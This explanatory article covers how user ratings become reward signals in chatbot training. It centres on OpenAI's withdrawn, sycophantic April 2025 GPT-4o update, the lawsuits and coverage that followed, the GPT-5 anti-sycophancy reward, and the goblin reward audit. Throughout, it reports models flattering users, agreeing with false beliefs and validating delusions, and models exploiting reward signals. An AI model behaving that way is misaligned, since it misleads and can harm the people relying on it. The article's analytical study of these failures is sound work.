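# Public disclosure of user-feedback reward signals in chatbot training

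## How user ratings become a training reward

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath their responses. The developer can use the clicks to see how well the product is doing, and also to train the next version of the model to write more of what users approved of. Ratings used in training act as a *user-feedback reward*. Developers have published very little about how they build these rewards or how much weight they give them. The best-known case is an update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new reward based on thumbs data had probably made the problem worse.

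Sycophancy means affirming or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks, "why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?" A sycophantic response offers reasons why the experts might lie, while a better one says that they are not lying. Shapira and colleagues count only agreement with a false belief that the user has signalled, so they exclude mistakes the model would make whatever the user thought. OpenAI uses the word more broadly, for responses that validate doubts, fuel anger or urge impulsive actions.

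### From text predictor to assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. It can then continue a document, but it will not reliably answer a question. Post-training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI describes supervised fine-tuning as the first step, in which the developer collects a broad set of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models, and trains the model to produce responses like them. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to a prompt. The training system gives each response a score, called the *reward signal*, and updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

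Some rewards are easy to compute. A program can check whether code passes its tests or whether a sum comes out right. Nobody knows how to write a program that checks whether a response is helpful, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict what people would say about it. The usual data are paired comparisons. A hired rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is a good deal easier than writing a good response from scratch, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, points out. The reward model then learns scores r that fit the raters' choices, most often through this formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

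P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. If A scores one point higher, the chance that the rater prefers A is 73%. After training, the reward model can score the many responses that reinforcement learning needs, without a human having to read them.

### From clicks to a score

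A thumbs rating applies to one response instead of comparing two, so the reward model has to be trained differently. It becomes a classifier that takes a conversation and a response and outputs the probability that the user would click thumbs-up.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, gives the fullest public description of this kind of reward model. It uses the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. The researchers chose the heart over the thumbs-up because it correlated more strongly with users returning. When a new user's share of hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds of that user still being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Neither figure shows that the liked responses caused users to return.

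The team then assembled a million examples from real traffic. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the response, and a label of 1 if the user had left a heart or 0 if not. Only about 0.1% of messages had hearts, so a classifier trained on the raw data could have been right 999 times in 1,000 by always predicting "no heart". The team therefore raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%. Given one new response with a heart and one without, the trained classifier would rank the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

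The zeros in this dataset are somewhat unreliable because a user who doesn't react may be annoyed or satisfied. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing was right, so the reward model gave valid refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried filtering out such examples with a safety classifier, but this helped only marginally, so they abandoned major filtering and relied on a separate safety reward to counter the effect.

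They also measured how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single responses instead of pairs. From a public set of paired comparisons, they kept one response from each pair at random, labelled it good or bad, and trained a classifier on these labels. The classifier was only about 3% less accurate than the standard method at picking the preferred response. That is encouraging for the format, but the test was easier than a real product would be, because the labelled responses were chosen at random rather than by users.

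OpenAI's post mentions an additional reward signal based on thumbs data but does not explain how the clicks became a score. In *Lecture 9*, from a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert interprets the signal as the output of a reward model. This is the natural reading, because users rated only the responses they saw, while reinforcement learning has to score new ones. Lambert also describes algorithms, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, that can train a chatbot directly on single responses marked good or bad, without a reward model.

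However the developer obtains it, the user-feedback score is usually one component among several. OpenAI lists the questions it has in mind when choosing rewards: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. In the simplest case the developer multiplies each component by a weight and adds up the results:

R = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + …

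If a response scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.3 for predicted approval, and the weights are 1 and 0.5, its total reward is 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95. The weights are hard to interpret without knowing the scale of each score. A weight of 0.5 can change the total by at most 0.5 if the score runs from 0 to 1, but by as much as 10 if it runs from −10 to 10.

Some weights set how much each task counts in training, rather than how scores for a single response are added together. Han and colleagues published weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for predicted hearts, depending on the version. Each of their reward models scored responses to its own set of prompts, so no response received a combined score from all three. Readers therefore need to know what a disclosed weight multiplied in order to interpret it.

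One more term keeps the model near its starting point. A reward model only approximates people's judgement, and if training pushes hard enough toward high scores, the chatbot will sooner or later produce responses that score well and serve users badly. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting, as Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, explains. In the form that Shapira and colleagues use, training maximises

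average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for different responses have moved from where they started, and is zero if nothing has changed. The number β is the *optimization pressure*. When β is small, the penalty for drifting is large and the model stays close to where it began, while a large β lets the reward dominate. Meta's training used a penalty of this type. For each prompt, the model generated four candidate responses and the system updated the model on the highest-scoring one, for about 10,000 steps.

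### How thumbs differ from hired raters' judgements

Hired raters judge the responses they are assigned, but users choose whether to rate and usually don't. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 developers for nine weeks as they used a coding assistant that Google runs for its own engineers. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), in 2% of the conversations. The paper attributes the low rate to people having little reason to interrupt their work.

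Research demonstrations have drawn much higher feedback rates. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that visitors to Meta's experimental chatbot liked between 3.4% and 4% of its turns and disliked about 3%. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes a later dataset from a Meta research chatbot, in which 31% of users left at least some feedback. People may well visit a demonstration expecting to judge it, so these figures are a poor guide to feedback rates in an everyday product.

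Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, found no public count of ChatGPT ratings, so they surveyed 526 users in May 2023. About 76% said they had given thumbs ratings, and just over half of those said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. This is hard to reconcile with Google's logs, but the respondents came partly from enthusiast forums and were describing their habits from memory. The survey is more useful for showing who rates. Daily users were somewhat more likely to give thumbs ratings than occasional users, and the most common reason for never having used any of the feedback buttons was not knowing about them.

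A low rating rate does harm mainly because the raters are not a random sample. People tend to click when a response delights them or, more often, when it fails, which can drastically skew a simple average. If 83 in 100 responses satisfy the user, and a dissatisfied user is ten times as likely to click as a satisfied one, there will be 170 thumbs-down for every 83 thumbs-up, and the product will appear to satisfy about a third of its users. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) cite a deployed system with roughly this gap, where the ratings showed 34% satisfaction against an estimated 83%, though the figures come from their own earlier filing.

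They also ran a simulation in which they knew the right answer, using GPT-4's scores of public data in place of real satisfaction. The plain average of the simulated ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when they supplied rough figures for how often users give a thumbs-up and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh thumbs-up. Versions of the correction without those figures were off by 22 to 33 points.

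For a reward model, the average rating matters less than how responses rank against each other. If dissatisfied users were ten times as likely to click regardless of the type of response, better responses would still rank above worse ones. The ranking can become distorted when the likelihood of clicking depends on the type of response. At Meta, hearts were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left one to end a conversation warmly. Messages containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The reward model learned to favor warmth and farewells, and Han and colleagues found that it was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones.

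A single rating is also harder to interpret than a comparison. When a rater prefers one of two responses to the same prompt, the difference must lie in the responses. A thumbs-down at the end of a long conversation might concern the last response, an earlier one, or the conversation as a whole. Users also rate on the spot, so someone who accepts a plausible but wrong answer may click thumbs-up and discover the error a week later. When Cooper and Zafiroglu examined ChatGPT's interface, users could not change a rating after submitting it.

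Users who rate a chatbot's responses are judging answers to their own prompts. Lambert raises a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, given the risk of sycophancy. A developer that hires raters can assign the two jobs to different people, but it can't do this with thumbs data, so a user with a mistaken belief ends up grading the response that corrects it. When *BlenderBot 3*'s developers had outside workers review users' ratings, the workers agreed with 79% of the dislikes but only 70% of the likes.

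Lambert notes that hired raters' comparisons are also biased toward agreeable responses, and Han and colleagues object that raters who follow a developer's guidelines may not share users' priorities. Users at least know what they wanted, and OpenAI still considers their ratings useful, reasoning that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### Other uses of the same clicks

A developer that says it uses feedback "to improve our models" has disclosed very little, because it can use the same click in several ways, and disclosing one use does not reveal the others.

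One use of ratings is to evaluate models before launch. OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Meta used its reward model to forecast the results of such tests. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts each version later received. A developer that releases whichever candidate users like best is selecting for approval, even if the ratings never enter a reward. If the ratings do enter the reward, a later test that counts thumbs is no longer an independent check on it.

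Ratings can also help a developer find training examples. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that OpenAI took responses that ChatGPT users had flagged as non-factual, added more labelled comparisons, and trained reward models that reduced GPT-4's tendency to make things up. This feedback was used to reward accuracy rather than pleasing the user.

User feedback may instead train a system separate from the models that write the responses. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router, a component that decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer each message. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company continuously trained the router on signals that included when users switched models, how often they preferred particular responses, and measured correctness. Training the router on preferences changes which model answers a question, and can do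 so without changing how either model writes.

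## Reading OpenAI's account of the April 2025 GPT-4o update

OpenAI explained the withdrawn GPT-4o update in two posts on its website. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, is a short statement for a general audience. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, is longer and more technical. Policy researchers, journalists and lawyers have since relied on the two posts, often to support claims that OpenAI didn't make.

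### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began sending the update to ChatGPT users on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

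By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) to reduce the flattery quickly without retraining the model. On Monday 28 April they began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published its first post on the night of 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025).

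OpenAI described the restored version only as an earlier one "with more balanced responses", and sources disagree about which it was. Hill and Valentino-DeVries date it to late March 2025, while *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates it to November 2024. The March date fits better with OpenAI's statement that it went back to the "previous" version. If that date is right, OpenAI restored a version that, the Times reports, was also sycophantic.

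### What OpenAI stated and what it only suspected

In the April post, OpenAI gives a single, unhedged explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's responses became "overly supportive but disingenuous" as a result. It is unclear what "short-term feedback" covers. It could mean the thumbs ratings in the training reward, or the reactions of test users, whose approval persuaded OpenAI to launch the update even though some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

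Three days later OpenAI gave a more detailed but less certain account. It still stated as fact that the update combined several changes, which were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (a feature that carries information from past conversations into new ones) and fresher data, "among others". It also stated as fact that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Outsiders can't check either statement directly, but both are awkward admissions that the company had little reason to invent.

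OpenAI qualified nearly everything it said about causes. Its "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part" once they were combined. It believed that "in aggregate" the changes had weakened the influence of its "primary reward signal". It said user feedback "can sometimes" favour agreeable responses and so had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. This explanation was presumably a hypothesis that a team formed in the week after the incident.

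OpenAI did not separately qualify its causal claim that the primary reward "had been holding sycophancy in check". The claim comes at the end of a hedged sentence and is easy to read as background, but it needs evidence as much as anything else in the post. To know that it was true, OpenAI would have had to train a model without the primary reward, or at least measure sycophancy while varying the reward's weight. The company has acknowledged that its launch process at the time included no specific test for sycophancy, though some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

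The words "in aggregate" show that OpenAI didn't blame the thumbs reward alone for weakening the primary one. The thumbs reward could have done so because adding any component reduces the primary reward's share of the total, even if nobody lowers its weight. It is less clear how memory or fresher data would have had this effect, and OpenAI didn't explain. They might, for example, have changed the prompts that the model practised on, so that the primary reward had less to correct.

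### What is missing

A reader who wanted to test OpenAI's explanation would need at least the following information, none of which is in either post:

- The weights before and after the update. OpenAI wrote that the set of reward signals and "their relative weighting" shape a model's behaviour, but it gave no weights, and no scales for the scores that the weights multiply.
- What the primary reward was. It might have been a reward model trained on hired raters' comparisons, a score for following OpenAI's published rules, or a blend of several things.
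- How the ratings became a reward. This includes how many ratings OpenAI used, which users they came from, and what it did with the great majority of responses that nobody rated.
- What each change contributed, including the changes that OpenAI left unnamed.
- Any ablation, which means repeating a training run with one ingredient removed to see what that ingredient did.
- The size of the effect. OpenAI called the new model "noticeably more sycophantic" but published no measurement of either version.

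The missing ablations are the most serious gap, and OpenAI may have had the materials to fill part of it. The company says it tests many small training changes separately and then combines them, and that each change in this update had "looked beneficial individually". If it kept the models from those separate tests, it could have run the same sycophancy test on all of them to see what each change did when added to the old recipe. But OpenAI suspected that the changes were harmful in combination, so it would also have needed to remove them one at a time from the new recipe. The company couldn't be expected to finish that work within four days of starting the rollback, so publishing a preliminary account was reasonable, but readers should treat it as preliminary.

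OpenAI's posts leave out another possible cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technology officials at US federal agencies, quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". If that message encouraged flattery, some of the flattery users saw did not come from the reward signals.

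Deleting a harmful instruction and adding a corrective one would both reduce flattery, but only the first would suggest that the original prompt was to blame. Any improvement from OpenAI's Sunday-night fix therefore can't show whether that prompt was the cause. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a post named after OpenAI's, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) chose to believe that the company had deleted the line "Try to match the user's vibe", though he noted that OpenAI had not confirmed it. Publishing both prompts would answer the question, and so would testing the withdrawn model with its predecessor's prompt.

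### Was the thumbs reward new?

In its April post, OpenAI treated thumbs feedback as a routine part of training, writing that it teaches its models to apply its rules for behaviour by "incorporating user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback". In May it wrote that the update had "introduced an additional reward signal" based on the same kind of data. Willison found the first post "relatively thin" and was delighted with the second. He was surprised that this appeared to be the first time OpenAI had used thumbs data in this way. The company had been collecting it for a couple of years.

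His reading is the natural one if "additional" means in addition to rewards of other kinds. Earlier versions of GPT-4o would then have had no thumbs reward, and OpenAI would have routinely used thumbs for something else, such as finding conversations to use as training examples. The update would be a fairly clean before-and-after case for the thumbs reward, and any sycophancy in the March version would have had a different cause.

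But OpenAI may have meant that it was adding to feedback rewards it already had. It had already used flags from ChatGPT users to help train reward models for GPT-4. If thumbs data already influenced GPT-4o's rewards in some form, the April update increased that influence, and the rollback left part of it in place. The March version would then be a poor guide to how GPT-4o would behave without user feedback, and readers would need to know the old weight to interpret the new one.

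OpenAI could resolve this by saying whether the version in use before 24 April had any reward derived from thumbs data. Remarks by its staff don't help much. Georgetown Law reports that Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, told Reddit users that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when incorporating user feedback, which is compatible with either reading.

### How the account changed in the retelling

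The most consequential exaggeration is Georgetown Law's statement that OpenAI "applied heavier weights on user satisfaction metrics". OpenAI had said that it added a reward, and had given no weights. The difference matters for judging OpenAI's conduct, because an engineer who raises an existing weight has decided that user approval should count for more. An engineer who adds a new reward and leaves the others alone may not notice that the primary reward now makes up a smaller share of the total. Georgetown Law may turn out to be right, but OpenAI's posts aren't enough to show it. Georgetown Law's otherwise thorough list of open questions for OpenAI doesn't include what the reward weights were.

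By December 2025, a similar claim had reached court in an amended complaint that the legal advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2025) filed for Allan Brooks, who says ChatGPT drew him into a delusion. The lawyers alleged that OpenAI had "deliberately adjusted" the reward model to prioritise user satisfaction over long-term safety or accuracy. The only support they cited was OpenAI's own account. OpenAI did add the thumbs reward on purpose, but the lawyers inferred that it put satisfaction ahead of safety or accuracy.

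Other writers have guessed at what the primary reward was. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, in The Innovation Attorney, calls it the model's "primary accuracy controls". Accuracy is a plausible guess, but OpenAI listed correctness as only one of several things it considers when choosing rewards. If the primary reward mostly reflected hired raters' preferences, which are biased toward agreement, it would have been a weaker check on sycophancy than "accuracy controls" suggests.

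Some coverage has also dropped OpenAI's hedges. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quoted the sentence about the weakened primary reward but left out the words "we believe in aggregate". Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) went further and reported that OpenAI had acknowledged the thumbs signal "had degraded its safety behavior". OpenAI had only called sycophancy a possible safety concern and the thumbs reward a likely contributor to it.

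Some lawyers have applied the posts to the wrong period. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a suicide attempt in March 2025 and quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing an update it released about four weeks after the attempt. Brooks's conversations took place in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. Both men may have been talking to a sycophantic model, but OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong in late April isn't evidence that they were.

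### What later reporting adds

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, and their account is the best evidence so far from inside the company. They report that several teams examined what had gone into the update, which staff called HH, and traced the problem to OpenAI giving too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

This supports the May post's central point that user approval entered the training and helped produce the flattery. It also goes further than the post by singling out one cause, where OpenAI had suggested several acting together. That should make a reader more confident that the thumbs reward mattered, but how much more depends on how the teams identified it, which the article doesn't describe. They may have repeated the training with a lower weight on that reward and found that the flattery disappeared, or they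 may have reviewed the list of changes and picked the most likely cause.

The journalists' word "weighted" is also ambiguous. It could refer to the weight of a reward or to the proportion of liked conversations among the training examples, which are different mechanisms with different remedies. The finding does not confirm Georgetown Law's claim either, because a weight can be too heavy without having increased.

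The reporting on the March version is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's account. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version, which staff called GG, was one of the "last couple of" updates that chief executive Sam Altman described as too sycophantic. OpenAI went back to it anyway because it didn't want to lose the version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Since March, Altman and other leaders had been getting strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. If this is right, the primary reward was not holding sycophancy in check very well before the April update. If the thumbs reward was new in that update, it could explain only the further increase in sycophancy.

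Some data supports this. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, ran the company's own classifiers on one of Brooks's conversations, which contained more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. According to Tech Justice Law, the classifiers flagged 83% of these messages for over-validation and 86% for unwavering agreement. This was a single conversation that had gone badly wrong, so the percentages don't show what typical use is like, but they do suggest that severe sycophancy persisted after the rollback. Someone with access to both versions could measure how much the April update had added by running the same prompts through each and applying the classifiers to the answers.

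### Did OpenAI want the flattery?

OpenAI wrote that the model had validated doubts and fuelled anger "in ways that were not intended". Some people never believed that this was unintended. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user of OpenAI's forum argued that it was more likely a strategy, because flattered users stay longer and eventually pay. The user offered no evidence beyond the model's behaviour and the company's incentives.

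The Florida Attorney General (2026) has since made much the same allegation in court. The complaint describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI designed to draw users into deeper conversations so that it could gain training data and sell more expensive subscriptions. Its passages on sycophancy rely on public material, including a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" around ten times as often as "no". That is evidence of how ChatGPT talks, but not of what OpenAI was trying to achieve in training, and a helpful assistant might well say "yes" much more often than "no". Eight more states sued in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these suits also present sycophancy as evidence of an effort to manipulate users and increase engagement.

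The Times investigation suggests that OpenAI accepted a risk of sycophancy in order to release a version that users preferred, but didn't set out to build a flatterer. Staff on the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone noticed the flattery before launch and set up a channel to discuss it, but OpenAI went ahead because the performance metrics were good. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* blurs the distinction between accepting that risk and intending the result when it summarises the investigation as showing that OpenAI optimised ChatGPT "specifically to boost interaction rates". Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe return visits as a measure that helped OpenAI choose between finished candidates, and don't report that return visits were rewarded in training.

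Internal records could settle the question, and investigators have asked for some. In June 2026 OpenAI received a subpoena from New York's attorney general, who was acting for a coalition of 42, according to Tech Times. It covers user engagement and, as Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices* notes, "model sycophancy". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would respond constructively. Training configurations and test results from April 2025 would be far better evidence than either post, though investigators may not publish what they receive.

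### The promise about long-term satisfaction

In the April post, OpenAI said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback in order to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This was its most specific commitment about the feedback reward, but it is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not define long-term satisfaction, give a method for measuring it, or say whether the measure would enter the training reward or only help it decide what to launch.

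The May post doesn't mention the promise. The improvements it lists, to launch approval, testing and communication, are worthwhile, but none of them changes a reward. At the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law observed that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them. Experts had already warned that a rollback wouldn't be enough. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune that a full solution would require substantial changes to how developers train models (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*).

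One way to measure long-term satisfaction is to see whether users come back. Meta trained on hearts partly for this reason. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company also pays attention to return visits "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

But the withdrawn update, HH, did well on this measure. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that test users were more likely to return daily to HH than to the alternatives. A reward for daily return would therefore have favoured HH. Those users might have tired of the flattery after a month or two, in which case a longer test would have caught the problem, though some people may keep returning to a chatbot that flatters them.

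OpenAI might get a better measure by asking users some weeks later whether the advice they received had turned out to be good. That would be slower and more expensive, and would compete with other goals. In October 2025, for example, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, sent staff a memo whose targets included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Giving long-term satisfaction a heavy weight could restrain flattery or encourage it, depending on how OpenAI measures satisfaction.

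### The claims and how to test them

The table lists OpenAI's main claims from the two posts, how confidently it stated each one, and what evidence would let someone test it.

| Claim | Confidence expressed | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs data | Stated as fact | A list of the reward components for the March and April versions |
| OpenAI focused too much on short-term feedback | Stated as fact, without defining the feedback | A record of where feedback entered training and the launch decision, and a training run that gives it less weight |
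| The changes together weakened the primary reward | "We believe" | The weights and score scales before and after the update |
| The primary reward had been holding sycophancy in check | Stated as fact inside a hedged sentence | Sycophancy scores for models trained with and without the primary reward |
| Each change contributed once combined with the others | "Early assessment"; "may have" | Ablations that remove the feedback, memory and data changes one at a time and in combination |
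| User feedback amplified the shift | "Can sometimes"; "likely" | The thumbs reward's scores for agreeable and accurate answers to the same prompts, and a training run without that reward |
| Memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse | Observed "in some cases", with no evidence of a broad effect | The same conversations with memory switched on and off, across many users |
| The restored version was more balanced | Stated as fact | The same sycophancy test on both versions, with the same system prompt |
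| OpenAI is revising its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction | Stated as work in progress | A definition of the measure, its weight, and how the withdrawn version scores on it |

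## What OpenAI and other developers have disclosed since

Since the two posts on GPT-4o, OpenAI has disclosed a reward added to reduce sycophancy and has investigated another that taught its models to talk about goblins. It has not explained what happened to the thumbs reward. Other chatbot companies have mostly disclosed even less about their rewards. Some developers that release their models openly, however, have published the formulas they train with.

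### A reward for being less sycophantic

OpenAI released GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, in August 2025. In the system card, it reports that it took conversations representative of real use, scored the model's responses for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal in training. In April, it had relied on a rollback and a new system prompt to reduce sycophancy. OpenAI notes in the card that a system prompt changes a model's outputs less than post-training does.

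OpenAI tested two versions: gpt-5-main, which answers quickly, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before answering. On a fixed set of messages that could elicit a bad response, GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040, where lower is better. Gpt-5-main's score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. The card's text swaps the scores of these two models, but its table lists them correctly. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

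The comparison was with the most recent GPT-4o, so it doesn't show how sycophantic the withdrawn version had been. OpenAI also doesn't explain the scale. A score of 0.145 could mean that about one response in seven was sycophantic, or that the average response was slightly sycophantic.

More importantly, OpenAI doesn't say whether the grader in these tests also supplied the reward. If it did, OpenAI tested the model with the same grader it had trained the model to satisfy. Suppose that grader reliably detects compliments but often misses responses that accept a false claim without challenging it. Training would remove the compliments but not the unchallenged claims, and the test would show a large improvement. The live tests used fresh conversations, so the model can't simply have learned the right answers to them, but the grader would still miss the same kinds of responses.

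To check its automated fact-checker, OpenAI had people independently assess claims that it had judged, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI reports no such check for sycophancy. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released a year later, identifies several alignment tests that OpenAI built after training had finished. It also notes that half the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. A similar disclosure about the sycophancy grader would have made the GPT-5 figures much easier to interpret. The improvement is probably real, because it is large and also appeared in live traffic, but the measured size depends on a grader that OpenAI has not described.

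The GPT-5 card also doesn't explain what happened to the reward based on thumbs data. OpenAI could have removed it, reduced its weight, or kept it and relied on the sycophancy reward to cancel its bad effects. In the last case, the thumbs reward would still encourage any sycophancy that users approved of and the grader missed. OpenAI doesn't disclose the weight of the sycophancy reward either, so readers can't estimate how strongly it would have opposed a reward for approval.

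### The goblin audit

The most detailed public audit of a single reward is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). OpenAI's models had begun regularly putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, and the company traced much of this to a reward for a playful style.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked for the word to be included in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't look alarming, and OpenAI seems not to have pursued them further until GPT-5.4 produced a larger one.

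A second analysis found that the creatures were concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The rate for Nerdy can be compared with the rate for everything else by dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses:

- Nerdy responses: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 = 26.7
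- All other responses: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 = 0.342
- Ratio: 26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78

A Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins, on average, as any other response.

That ratio doesn't show that a reward was responsible. The Nerdy system prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which might produce some mentions of goblins without any special training. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also be more likely to ask about fantasy games. OpenAI suspected its training because mentions of the creatures had become more common from one model to the next.

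To test this, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the scores of responses that its models had written during reinforcement learning. It compared responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to responses with either word, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

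Comparing responses to the same task is a good design because it rules out the explanation that some tasks are better suited to goblins, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the word. A response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. OpenAI could have separated the effect of the word from that of the playfulness by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and rescoring the response, but it doesn't report having done so.

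OpenAI also doesn't say how many datasets it examined (76.2% could mean 16 out of 21 or 160 out of 210) or how much higher the scores were. It says that it unknowingly gave "particularly high rewards" for creature metaphors, but it published no weight for the Nerdy reward, so readers can't tell how strongly that reward influenced training compared with the others.

#### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the prompt started much lower. The same model writes both kinds of response, and reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a habit learned under one prompt will stay limited to that prompt.

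The habit could also pass from one round of training to the next, because developers often reuse a model's own responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Once the reward had made creatures more common in the responses, a model trained on those responses became even more likely to mention creatures. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used as verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

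GPT-5.5 supports the idea that the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy personality. It never launched with that personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without it. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause. The company hasn't shown how much of the spread came from reused responses and how much happened within reinforcement learning, and it describes its conclusion as what the evidence "suggests".

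OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It then removed the reward from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it added an instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures and published a command for users who wanted them back. Removing the reward and filtering the data were both sensible, but OpenAI did them together, so an ablation would show which one mattered more, while a later drop in goblin mentions won't.

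#### What it means for feedback rewards

OpenAI could examine a thumbs reward in the same way. It would take prompts in which a user states a false belief, find responses from the training run that agreed with the user and others that corrected the user, and check which kind each reward had scored higher. This would require the old responses and either the reward models or their saved scores, but no new training run. If OpenAI kept these from April 2025, it could still do this for the withdrawn version of GPT-4o. OpenAI says the goblin investigation has given its researchers new tools for auditing models.

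The way goblins spread also suggests that narrow assurances can mislead. Even if a company truthfully says that it uses thumbs ratings only to train casual conversation, the model could still become more agreeable when someone asks about a medicine. Anyone checking such a statement needs to test the model outside the setting where the developer applied the reward.

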